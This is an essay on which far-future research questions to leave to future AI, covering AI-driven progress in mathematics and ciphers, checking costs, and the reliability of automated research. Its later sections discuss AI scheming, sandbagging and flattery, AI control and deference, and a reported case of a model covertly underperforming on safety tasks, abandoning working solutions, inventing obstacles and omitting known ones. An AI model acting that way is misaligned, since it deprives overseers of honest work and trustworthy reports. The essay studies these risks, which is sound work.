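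Variety mattered more than quantity. Training on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known types of fold produced a worse model than training on 5,000 chains chosin at random from all of them. Ahdritz and colleagues also caution that the model didn't learn rarer structural features in the short runs. Still, several thousand varied structures, a small part of the archive, did much more to improve AlphaFold than the rest. The same may be true of worked examples in other fields. Ten careful studies of very different questions about digital minds might help later AI research more than a hundred studies of one question.

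### Questions without an answer key

Biologists can compare a protein's predicted structure with its measured one. DeepMind used such comparisons to train AlphaFold, and the organisers of CASP used them to test it on structures that no entrant had seen. DeepMind also used them to check AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy, which were a good guide to which predictions to trust.

Nobody can measure which way of dividing up galaxies is right. An AI trained on a thousand essays about it could learn what people have argued, and perhaps become very good at writing essays that experts admire, but the essays wouldn't show it which conclusions are correct. The training part of the parallel therefore mostly fails for questions about values. Early work on those questions would have to help in other ways, such as by clarifying concepts.

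But many far-future questions have parts that people can check. A plan for governing space relies on forecasts about costs and government actions, and some of those forecasts will prove right or wrong within a few years. Experts can also often agree that an argument contains a mistake even when they disagree about its conclusion. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting examples of identified errors to help AI systems keep people from making big mistakes.

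Early researchers may therefore do the most good by turning a question that AI can't yet help with into one that it can. A reply to the post on additive and multiplicative research recommends three kinds of work for the period before AI does most research. The first is whatever people need to speed up research safely. The second is work that AI will struggle to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions. The third is problems that a few years of effort could make easy for AI to speed up, such as those in the theoretical work of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. For digital minds, this might mean finding an experiment whose result would count for or against a theory of which systems have welfare. AI could then run thousands of versions of the experiment.

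Biologists also used protein structures long before AlphaFold, for example to design drugs, so the crystallographers' work would have been useful without it. A detailed rule for sharing out galaxies has no such immediate use, so writing one mainly as an example for future AI is riskier than the crystallographers' work was.

### Bringing the tools forward

Besides researching a question now or waiting for better tools, people can try to make the tools arrive sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend this for tools that would help people avoid existential catastrophes. Some, such as systems for forecasting, fact-checking or philosophy, would help people understand their situation. Others would help groups cooperate by negotiating agreements or verifying treaties. Still others would address particular dangers, for example by automating research on AI safety or screening for dangerous viruses.

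They don't expect anyone to bring a major tool forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools soon after it becomes possible. For the most obviously profitable tools, the gain may be only weeks or months. For tools that few customers will pay for, or that are harder to imagine, it could be many months or years. They think a short gain can still matter when AI is advancing fast, because a protective tool may then arrive before the danger it protects against.

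The example from the first section shows which questions would benefit from getting the tools sooner. In that example, people had already done 10 researcher-years of work and added 10 more each year for five years, until tools raised the pace to 1,000 a year. The table shows the effect of getting the tools a month earlier.

| When the decision comes | Total work if the tools arrive on time | Total work if they arrive a month early | Increase |
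|---|---|---|---|
| On the day the tools were due | 60 | 143 | 138% |
| 1 month after that day | 143 | 226 | 58% |
| 1 year after | 1,060 | 1,143 | 8% |
| 10 years after | 10,060 | 10,143 | 0.8% |

Under logarithmic returns, the month is worth about 100 times as much in the top row as in the bottom one. Faster tools therefore help little with a question like how to divide galaxies, which will get plenty of AI research anyway. They help much more with a question that must be answered around the time the tools arrive, which may be true of how to treat digital minds.

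Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways to speed up the development and adoption of a chosen tool. People can collect data and write tests for it, or build scaffolding, which is software that helps an existing model do a particular task. They can persuade companies and governments to allocate computing power to it. They can also remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, for instance by making the tool easier to use or preparing an institution to adopt it. People can do much of this without anyone else's permission, whereas delaying a harmful technology often requires wide agreement.

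They thought in 2025 that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools, and that the right share could later pass half. A sceptical reader suggested closer to 5 per cent. Politicians and businesses already want better forecasts and easier negotiations, the reader argued, so specialists should concentrate on automating research into AI safety, governance and strategy, where companies have less to gain. A co-author replied that even a short gain in time could be worthwhile, and that the most profitable tools wouldn't necessarily be the most important.

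The obsolescence argument applies to tool-building too. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of older translation software, which deep learning made obsolete, and warns that later automation might make today's investments trivially easy to repeat. It recommends aiming for gains that come soon, and preferring good datasets to scaffolding that suits only one generation of models. It also considers whether better tools could speed up AI in general and leave less time to prepare. It expects negotiation tools to have very little of this effect, but automating research in one area could help automate it in others, which it would count as a drawback.

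Instead of building tools for a particular question, researchers could work on scalable oversight, meaning ways to keep control of AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves. This was the preference of the reader who doubted that AI would need human supervisors for long. Better oversight would let people use more powerful AI at the same level of risk, which would help with every question at once. The post's author objected that nobody can measure this risk scientifically without the fundamental research that the reader wanted to put second. The reader answered that it would be enough for a safety team to be equally worried about two plans. That would work for choosing between plans, but only if the team worried about the right things.

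### Should strategists hand over their own field?

A reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* asked Forethought whether, if so much research can wait for AI, its staff should do strategy research at all or just try very hard to make the handover to AI go well. The reader conceded that the two options might not differ much in practice, since doing a lot of strategy research could be the best way to produce training data for AI.

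The objection fails for urgent questions because people need those answers before better tools can take over the work. It is much stronger for questions that can wait, and it affects how researchers should work on them as well as how much. Researchers preparing to hand over their work would not only write up their conclusions but also record dead ends, explain why one argument was better than another, and choose varied cases over a long series of similar ones. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend finding tasks that come up often and have clear inputs and outputs, documenting them in a standard way, and starting to use AI for them slightly before it seems worthwhile.

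Work meant to be handed over to better tools is also needed sooner than the answers themselves. If good research tools arrive in 2031, a set of test problems for AI research on space governance will be useful that year, even if nobody has to decide how to divide up other star systems until long afterwards. If the problems aren't ready, somebody will have to write them before the AI's answers are of much use. Writing them might take a few weeks if people already know what a good answer looks like, and years if they don't.

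## How fast is AI making research cheaper?

Pure mathematics already has the kind of tools that the obsolescence argument predicts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts the solutions. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results by AI. Mathematicians had solved at most 31 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and no more than four in any single year. The recent pace is therefore at least 70 times the earlier average.

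The wave included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic produced the proof in November with the company's Claude models.

A faster pace doesn't mean that research costs 70 times less, because AI companies have spent heavily on famous problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 28 winners of the Fields Medal complained in an open letter that the companies were using open problems as a benchmark for new models. Ranking problems by mentions also selects for fame, so the pace may be lower for little-known problems. But AI has done more than find counterexamples, single cases that refute a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter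 of the human results of the past decade.

Historical ciphers became easy even more suddenly. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ones. In October he told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, as The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* reports. One of these people, the engineer Carter Church, had never tried to break a historical cipher before. He gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model a poor scan of a letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Deciphering it by hand could have taken weeks. The model ran for about six hours, and Church spent a few evenings on it, according to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026).

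Church says that such ciphers often sit unread because historians have more important problems. Cheap tools brought in outsiders who worked on the ones experts had left. Something similar is happening in mathematics, where an 18-year-old student in France launched a website in late November that lets anyone set an AI agent to work on open problems. Within days it listed 2,616 as solved, most of them not well known. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that nobody will use better tools on neglected far-future questions. Still, an amateur who spends a few evenings deciphering a letter gets a definite result, which may not be true of someone developing a theory of how to treat digital minds.

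### The price of an answer

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by a model it hadn't made public. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at 100 to 1,000 dollars. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63 per cent of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27 per cent.

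But OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per success, nearly eleven times what it spent on each problem.

A controlled test of models gives a similar figure. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems from a collection associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom had picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each system worked alone, with a budget of 300 dollars per problem, and had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. If it spent its full budget on all 68, each solution cost about 10,000 dollars.

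For comparison, 10,000 dollars pays for about three and a half weeks of work by a mathematician who costs an employer 150,000 dollars a year. Experts had failed for decades to solve many of these problems, so the price is remarkably low. But it is the price of solving some problem on a long list. OpenAI's model left about nine in ten of its problems unsolved, and GPT-6 Astra left 66 of 68. People researching the far future usually need the answer to a particular question, and they can't yet count on AI to provide it.

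AI's speed-up of routine work is more predictable. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day with an earlier OpenAI model on work that would previously have taken him weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. That is perhaps ten or fifteen times faster, for tasks he already knew how to do.

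### AI research inside the companies

AI is also doing more of the research that improves AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records, including messages between staff, and used its own models to rate the work.

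Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic counts AI as having "led" work at level 4 of a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, where people work without AI, to 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

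These shares don't show how much faster the work goes. If the 26 per cent that Claude led took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. A Princeton computer scientist made a similar point about software in a keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Coding was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and he thinks AI isn't reducing that part.

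METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff hadn't expected so large an effect.

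A doubling in the speed of progress can't be compared directly with the hundredfold rise in capacity that Vaintrob and colleagues use as their marker, because progress can speed up much less than labour grows. In Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment, at least 2,500 times as much labour made progress only about 20 times as fast, because computing power stayed the same. Research labour at Anthropic may therefore have grown much more than twofold, but how much of it would be good at strategy is a separate question.

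OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (in this case, OpenAI's own code) after the first and largest stage of its training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

The fall in loss accelerated steeply in 2026, but that doesn't show how much cheaper research has become. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Loss also misses much of the progress in AI models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came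 from later stages of training. He also mentions Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

Events in mathematics make the loss figures more important to someone deciding which research to postpone. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After it upgraded a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began solving long-standing questions one after another. Nobody had known in advance that this would happen at that loss. A kind of research can apparently go from expensive to cheap within months, and it is hard to predict from a steady trend in loss which kind will be next.

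### The cost of checking

Progress looks slower in ordinary work than in tests. Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the tasks AI can handle there are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted. Lee (2026) gives a likely reason in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Benchmarks mostly use self-contained tasks with easily verified results, whereas at work it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well.

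Mathematics is at the easy end of this range. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean code. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that a day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in it. They could do so long before anybody understood the proof, because a computer had checked it. Ciphers have a built-in check too. Church told Live Science (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*) that a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing a coherent message that fitted the history.

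An easy check helps developers train a model and also lets users tolerate a high failure rate. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and concentrate on the few hundred promising results. If a model wrote 4,000 plausible essays on ethics and a tenth were right, readers would have to work out which ones were right.

A simple formula shows what this does to the price:

```
cost of a right answer  =  (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that are right
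```

Suppose each attempt at an answer costs 500 dollars and one in ten is right. A computer can check some answers for almost nothing, but others take an expert a week to check, which costs 3,000 dollars.

| Who checks the answer | Cost of a right answer | If AI becomes 100 times cheaper | If AI is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer | $5,000 | $50 | $1,000 |
| An expert, for a week | $35,000 | $30,050 | $7,000 |

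If the AI became a hundred times cheaper, the first kind of answer would too, but the second would cost only 14 per cent less. For questions that need expert judgement, making the AI right more often or finding quicker ways to check it would help far more. The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that a week is enough, when a rule for dividing up galaxies would take longer.

Even in mathematics, a computer checks only whether a proof establishes a given statement. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the original question. The French student's website has recorded cases in which AI agents gave valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Mathematicians can usually check the match by reading a few lines, but for many far-future questions, finding a precise statement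 is most of the work. People who ask what they would owe to digital minds don't yet agree on what counts as one mind, let alone what counts as an answer.

Some questions fall between these extremes because people can check the answers only slowly. Near-term forecasts are an example, though a prediction about 2045 is no easier to check today than an essay. In physics, only experiments can decide between theories that are equally consistent. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and failed. That is at least 20 times what Leech and colleagues estimate for a typical result in the October release. One failure is weak evidence, but it fits the article's suggestion that AI is overtaking deductive fields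 first.

The figures for mathematics, ciphers and AI research don't directly measure how much cheaper research in philosophy or strategy has become, because none of them comes from a test of AI on those subjects. But they make it likely that the parts of this research that can be checked quickly, such as proofs, code and calculations, have fallen in cost much more than the rest.

### New answers and new questions

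Checking may not be the only obstacle. In his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord doubted that AI could yet produce the rare ideas that start new fields. He was impressed that an AI had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about the distances between points by connecting two areas of mathematics not previously known to be related. But he regards proof as only one part of a mathematician's job. Mathematicians also have to pick out the interesting statements from infinitely many true ones, and invent theories that make new questions possible. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, for example, nobody could ask precisely how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord said that AI systems hadn't shown any ability to invent such theories, though he granted that they might soon.

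The Princeton keynote speaker went further and thought that language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between unrelated fields that people associate with great discoveries. Results since then count heavily against him. Roman Sauer, a mathematician, has a favourite trick that replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding the trick in two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions, to problems he thought "could not be farther apart".

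In November, Claude proved a conjecture about the limits of computation that Leslie Valiant had posed in 1979. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua told Globes, for *Approaching super-intelligence*, that a human mathematician would never have thought of using the tools Claude chose. Shashua runs an AI startup and so has an interest in AI seeming impressive, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also credits the October papers with clever new ideas. He expects that mathematicians who understood those ideas could use them to do all sorts of new things. A week after an AI refuted Erdős's conjecture about distances, human researchers had already adapted its method to refute another major conjecture.

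Ord's claim is narrower, and much of it is consistent with these results. One of OpenAI's most striking papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that another mathematician had thought was "complete science fiction". Yet according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. So AI can make a great deal of progress by combining what people already know. It is harder to tell from the October release whether AI can choose good questions, because OpenAI gave the model its problems.

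A mathematician with 45 years' experience argues in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* that knowing which questions to ask matters in practice. His example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans. Its inventors had to ask the right questions first, and he believes today's models wouldn't have known how. This is an informed guess, since nobody has tested it.

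Ord's doubt matters more for some far-future questions than for others. Economists and philosophers already have theories of bargaining, property and fair division, so an AI that is good at combining existing ideas might make a lot of progress on how to divide galaxies. The welfare of digital minds could be harder, because someone will have to invent a new concept if none of our present ones fits a being that can run as a thousand copies.

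### Ten years on a problem that AI then solves

Some mathematicians have already experienced what the obsolescence argument predicts. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, wept when OpenAI released its papers in October, because many of the problems he was working on had been solved at once. He recovered quickly. He told the Guardian that when your house is destroyed you cry, but you can build another just as beautiful (reported in *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, in the Greek paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026). Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, twice saw a model solve on its first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on. "I feel useless," one code-breaker told another, Tomokiyo.

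How much such people lost depends on what they had finished. By Bostrom's measure, proving a theorem in 2017 that AI would otherwise have proved in 2026 gave the world nine more years to use it. Ten years of work without a result gave the world much less, unless someone could use parts of it. Sauer's trick was one such part, and so was a partial key by the cipher historian Daniel Tant, which explained 33 of the 155 signs in the Napoleonic letter, covering about a third of its text. Tant had catalogued the key under a different general's name, and nobody had connected it with the letter until GPT-6 Astra found it online and tried it. Both men's work stayed useful because they had published it, which is a good reason for anyone with a half-solved problem to do the same.

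Expertise in the subject also keeps some value. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says that the ideas in the AI proofs she has examined are hard to find, and that somebody now needs to make them clear. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two results from the summer of 2026. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, showed mathematicians that they had been approaching it wrongly, and they soon understood why. A huge advance on Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s with special properties, came with no indication of how anyone had reached it. An engineer may be content with a matrix that works, but a government that must defend a rule for sharing out space will need to know the reasons for it.

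So far, AI has mostly reduced the work of answering questions that people can state precisely and check quickly. Someone who has spent ten years on far-future questions has probably worked on a few of these without thinking of them as a separate kind. She may have been trying to prove, for example, which ways of dividing resources satisfy a given list of fairness conditions. She should try giving the problem to an AI before she spends another year on it. Deciding which conditions belong on the list is still slow, and she may be better prepared for it after ten years of seeing what each one rules out.

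## Can the later research be relied on?

A researcher who leaves a question to AI needs three things besides better tools. Somebody has to use the tools on her question, the results have to be sound, and the decision-makers have to hear about the results and believe them. If each has a 90 per cent chance, given that the ones before it have happened, the chance of all three is 73 per cent. By Ord's calculation, with 100 units of AI work, today's research on the question would then keep about 28 per cent of its value. That falls to about 20 per cent if the decision-makers would be as likely to ignore a human's answer as an AI's.

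Soundness is the hardest of these to establish, because research can look finished without being right.

### How automated research could go wrong

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether AI can take over the work of aligning a superintelligence. He focuses on what the alignment researcher Jan Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for this before an aligned superintelligence. An alignment MVP can't be harder to build, since an aligned superintelligence would also count as one, and having one would speed up the rest of the work.

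People might reach the milestone and still fail, either because no amount of research at that level is enough or because they give it too little time, computing power or attention. They might also never reach it. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of taking control from people would also be capable of first-rate alignment research, so he worries less that AI systems will lack the ability than that they will have it but not do the research safely when asked.

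Later research done by AI systems might be unreliable because a system is scheming, meaning that it works against its overseers to gain power. It might hide faults in its research or deliberately do worse than it could (sandbagging). A system that isn't scheming could also do poor research. Alignment is a young field, with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback, and developers may not bother with the tedious work of adapting a model to it. People may also be unable to tell good research from bad, in which case training could reward a model for flattering its readers' opinions or cheating on the test.

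Most of this also applies to far-future questions. The welfare of digital minds probably has even fewer experts than alignment does, and companies have less to gain from automating research on it.

### When thinking is the only check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In some work, they only have to see whether a number has improved, such as how well a model predicts text. Most sciences require more judgement, but experiments and mathematics constrain it, and experts have come to agree on a great deal. In what he calls conceptual research, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and have to judge the work without first seeing the answer. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. Einstein's theory of relativity introduced new concepts but doesn't belong in this category, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

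People have a much weaker record of agreeing about conceptual research, which suggests to Carlsmith that they aren't very good at judging it. He grants that the milestone requires only work as good as the top experts', and that philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they reject the conclusions. But in alignment it isn't clear who the top experts are. Carlsmith cites a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, that people had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or another researcher, Paul Christiano, and couldn't settle it even though both were honest and human.

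When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can consider how it was produced. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the details would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reader of a colleague's essay on digital minds assumes the colleague was trying to get it right. To assume the same of an AI, the reader would need evidence from its behaviour elsewhere or its internal workings.

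People can also use AI to help check AI, by dividing a judgement into smaller ones or having two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Carlsmith is unsure how much such methods can achieve. He doubts that even a huge team of ordinary online workers could assess new research in string theory by splitting up the task and listening to AI debates about it.

### Starting with what people can test

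Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful, because much of alignment research is ordinary experimental science. In one of his examples, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. Such experiments run at computer speed, and researchers can examine the inside of a model far more easily than a neuroscientist can examine a brain. Companies also want to automate biology and other sciences, which gives them a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems with checking results.

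If AI can take over the experimental work first, people can use a great deal of it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. Carlsmith suggests several experiments:

- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those readers notice.
- Ask a model whose training data stop at a certain date to forecast what happened afterwards.
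- Train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. The result is evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for them to check.

These experiments would help, but each tests a substitute for the work people care about. A method that catches planted mistakes may miss the ones that everybody makes. The last experiment also relies on a pattern continuing beyond what anyone can check.

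Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has seen a model's good behaviour fail to carry over to a new task. He told the interviewer Tom Reed about Sparrow, a model that he and his colleagues at DeepMind trained around 2022. They taught it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and then to write poetry. Its factual answers remained free of racism, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Sparrow was far weaker than today's models, and Irving accepts that models may generalise better as they improve, but he thinks AI companies rely on this too much.

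### The part of alignment that can't wait

Part of alignment can't be postponed and left to AI, however powerful the later tools are. People can let AI settle a question only if it is already reliable enough to do so. If the question is how to make AI reliable, they need at least part of the answer before they can trust AI to supply the rest.

Asking AI only about other subjects doesn't avoid the problem, as Ajeya Cotra argued in an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, when she worked for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Her example is an AI that might later want to threaten people with a biological weapon. It would have a reason to do poor work on defences against such weapons, and also on tools that help people think clearly, since those people might notice that it is misaligned. Similarly, an AI that wanted the resources of space for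 itself would be a bad adviser on how to share them.

An AI's research on the welfare of digital minds may be hard to rely on even if the AI has no hidden aims. It would be advising people on how to treat systems like itself, and its developers may have trained it to talk about its own welfare in a particular way.

The usual reply is that AI needs only modest reliability at first, and people can build on that. Carlsmith points out that developers don't have to make great progress in physics to create an AI that can do physics. Similarly, they may be able to create an AI that does good conceptual alignment research without first doing much of it themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that this mainly takes a lot more experimental work of the kind people already do. Early systems also don't have to be trustworthy in everything, because people can give them tasks with checkable results and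 restrict what else they can do.

In *AI for AI safety*, the preceding essay in his series, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but, given people's precautions, can't overpower humanity. Cotra hopes that AI at about this stage could help people manage the risks of the next generation, that generation could help with the one after it, and so on. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers the point at which people let AI do virtually all of this work and make the strategic decisions too. He thinks it is safest to use systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

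Reliability can also decline from one generation of AI systems to the next. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing it on intact, the chance that it survives ten generations is only about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per generation, it is about 90 per cent. These figures apply only if nobody repairs faults later, so continued checking could improve the odds. But the checks are likely to be weakest in the last generations, when the systems are most powerful.

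Irving's view of the companies' plans depends on those last steps. In the interview with Reed in June 2026, he said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all combine training models to have a good character, using models to supervise models, and monitoring them closely. He thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will. The companies' evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and he expects a marked change once models surpass the people supervising them. A serious failure of alignment may be irreversible, so developers might not be able to try again as they can after producing a weak model. Irving now helps run Resolution, a non-profit that looks for alternatives, so he has a stake in the plans being incomplete, but he is right that nobody has yet tested them on a superintelligence.

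His objection counts less against Carlsmith's milestone, which requires AI only to match top human experts. If AI at that level can produce a sound study of how to govern space, people could get the study without trusting anything smarter than themselves. They would need much stronger evidence before letting a superintelligence decide how to govern space.

Some people reject the stepwise approach. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, think AI can't safely give meaningful help until alignment has advanced radically. They also think this advance will require people with enhanced abilities, and so probably a long pause in AI development. If they are right, postponing alignment until the tools improve would be a disastrous mistake. Postponing the question of how to share out galaxies would do little harm, because people could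 study it without AI during the pause.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did less work on some safety research without telling the user. Staff had noticed in August that the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable.

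Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and about 16 per cent when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

| Attempts by Astra that OpenAI counted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without explicit decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any sign of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

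OpenAI looked for these decisions and doubts in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The last row suggests that ethical doubt is connected with the drop, but not that the doubt causes it. The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, and OpenAI couldn't establish why. OpenAI's simplest explanation is excessive caution. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. But the model could still have motives that don't appear in its written reasoning. The test covered only coding, so it doesn't show how the model performs on philosophy or policy.

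A loss of 40 per cent would hardly matter to someone waiting for tools a hundred times as productive, if she knew about it. The danger, as OpenAI notes, is that researchers may conclude that a method can't work when the model didn't try it properly. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

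### Will anyone do the work?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they will increasingly rely on AI to make later AI safe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said the plan would most likely fail because the companies wouldn't put much effort into it. At that time, none of them had said what share of its AI and staff labour would go to safety once AI was rapidly improving itself. Each would also be under great pressure to stay ahead of the others. She imagined a company with AI equal to 100,000 very capable people, of whom perhaps 100 would work on safety.

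For alignment, 100 of the 100,000 could be far too few, because the other 99,900 might be making AI more powerful and the problem more urgent. A question about distant galaxies doesn't get harder as AI advances, so the total amount of work matters more than the share. Ten of the 100,000 could do as much in a year as ten human researchers. But someone has to assign even those ten, and Cotra observes that moral philosophy isn't high on the list of things people want to pay for.

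It would be hard to force the companies to do more. If they agreed to spend half their computing on safety, they might break antitrust law. If a government required it, inspectors would need deep technical knowledge to decide what counted as safety research. Cotra would like companies to increase that share steadily as their models improve, since large corporations are bad at changing course suddenly.

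There may be little time for the later research. Wiblin, summarising the interview, writes that in Cotra's view uncontrollably powerful superintelligence could arrive a year or less after AI automates AI research. She would much prefer ten years or more. If AI's abilities are as uneven in that period as Ord fears, Cotra thinks it would partly help to have the AI that is good at AI research build models that are better at neglected subjects such as ethics and policy. This is another job that somebody would have to choose over making AI more powerful.

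Outsiders could do the neglected work if they had access to good enough models. Cotra expects the leading companies to be close rivals at the start of the period and therefore willing to sell access. She is much less sure about later, when a company with a large lead might keep its best systems to itself, or charge a very high price because it could use the computing power to train better ones.

When Cotra spoke, more than 80 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries. She thinks that within a few years most of it might have to go on computing instead, and that funders should prepare. They can keep testing how well AI does the work they fund, and track how much of their money already goes on it. To protect themselves against rising computing prices, they can buy shares in chip makers, or buy chips and rent them out until they need them. They may also have to change how they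 make decisions. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually proposed a grant and up to four layers of managers considered it, a process poorly suited to spending a billion dollars quickly.

A rush for computing could undo much of the gain from saving money for later research. In the earlier example, a million dollars would buy 500 researcher-years once costs had fallen a hundredfold. If prices then rose twentyfold, it would buy only 25, which is still five times as much as today. But a funder who was refused access to the best models might get less research done than by hiring people now.

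### Getting the answer to those who decide

A sound answer won't help if it stays inside the company that produced it or comes from a source that nobody with power believes. Irving told Reed that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. Officials abroad took much more notice when the AI Security Institute presented its own findings together with those of outside groups such as METR than they would have if the outside groups had gone alone. AI-written advice on space governance may likewise need a trusted institution to vouch for it, especially if models from rival companies or countries give different advice.

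Institutions also have to be able to use the tools. Cotra notes that red tape makes it harder for governments than for companies to adopt AI, so regulators could end up with far worse tools than industry. She adds that even if AI designed a good agreement between the United States and China, people from both countries would still have to meet and ratify it. It could take years for people to become familiar with the idea of such an agreement, so she thinks work on this should start now.

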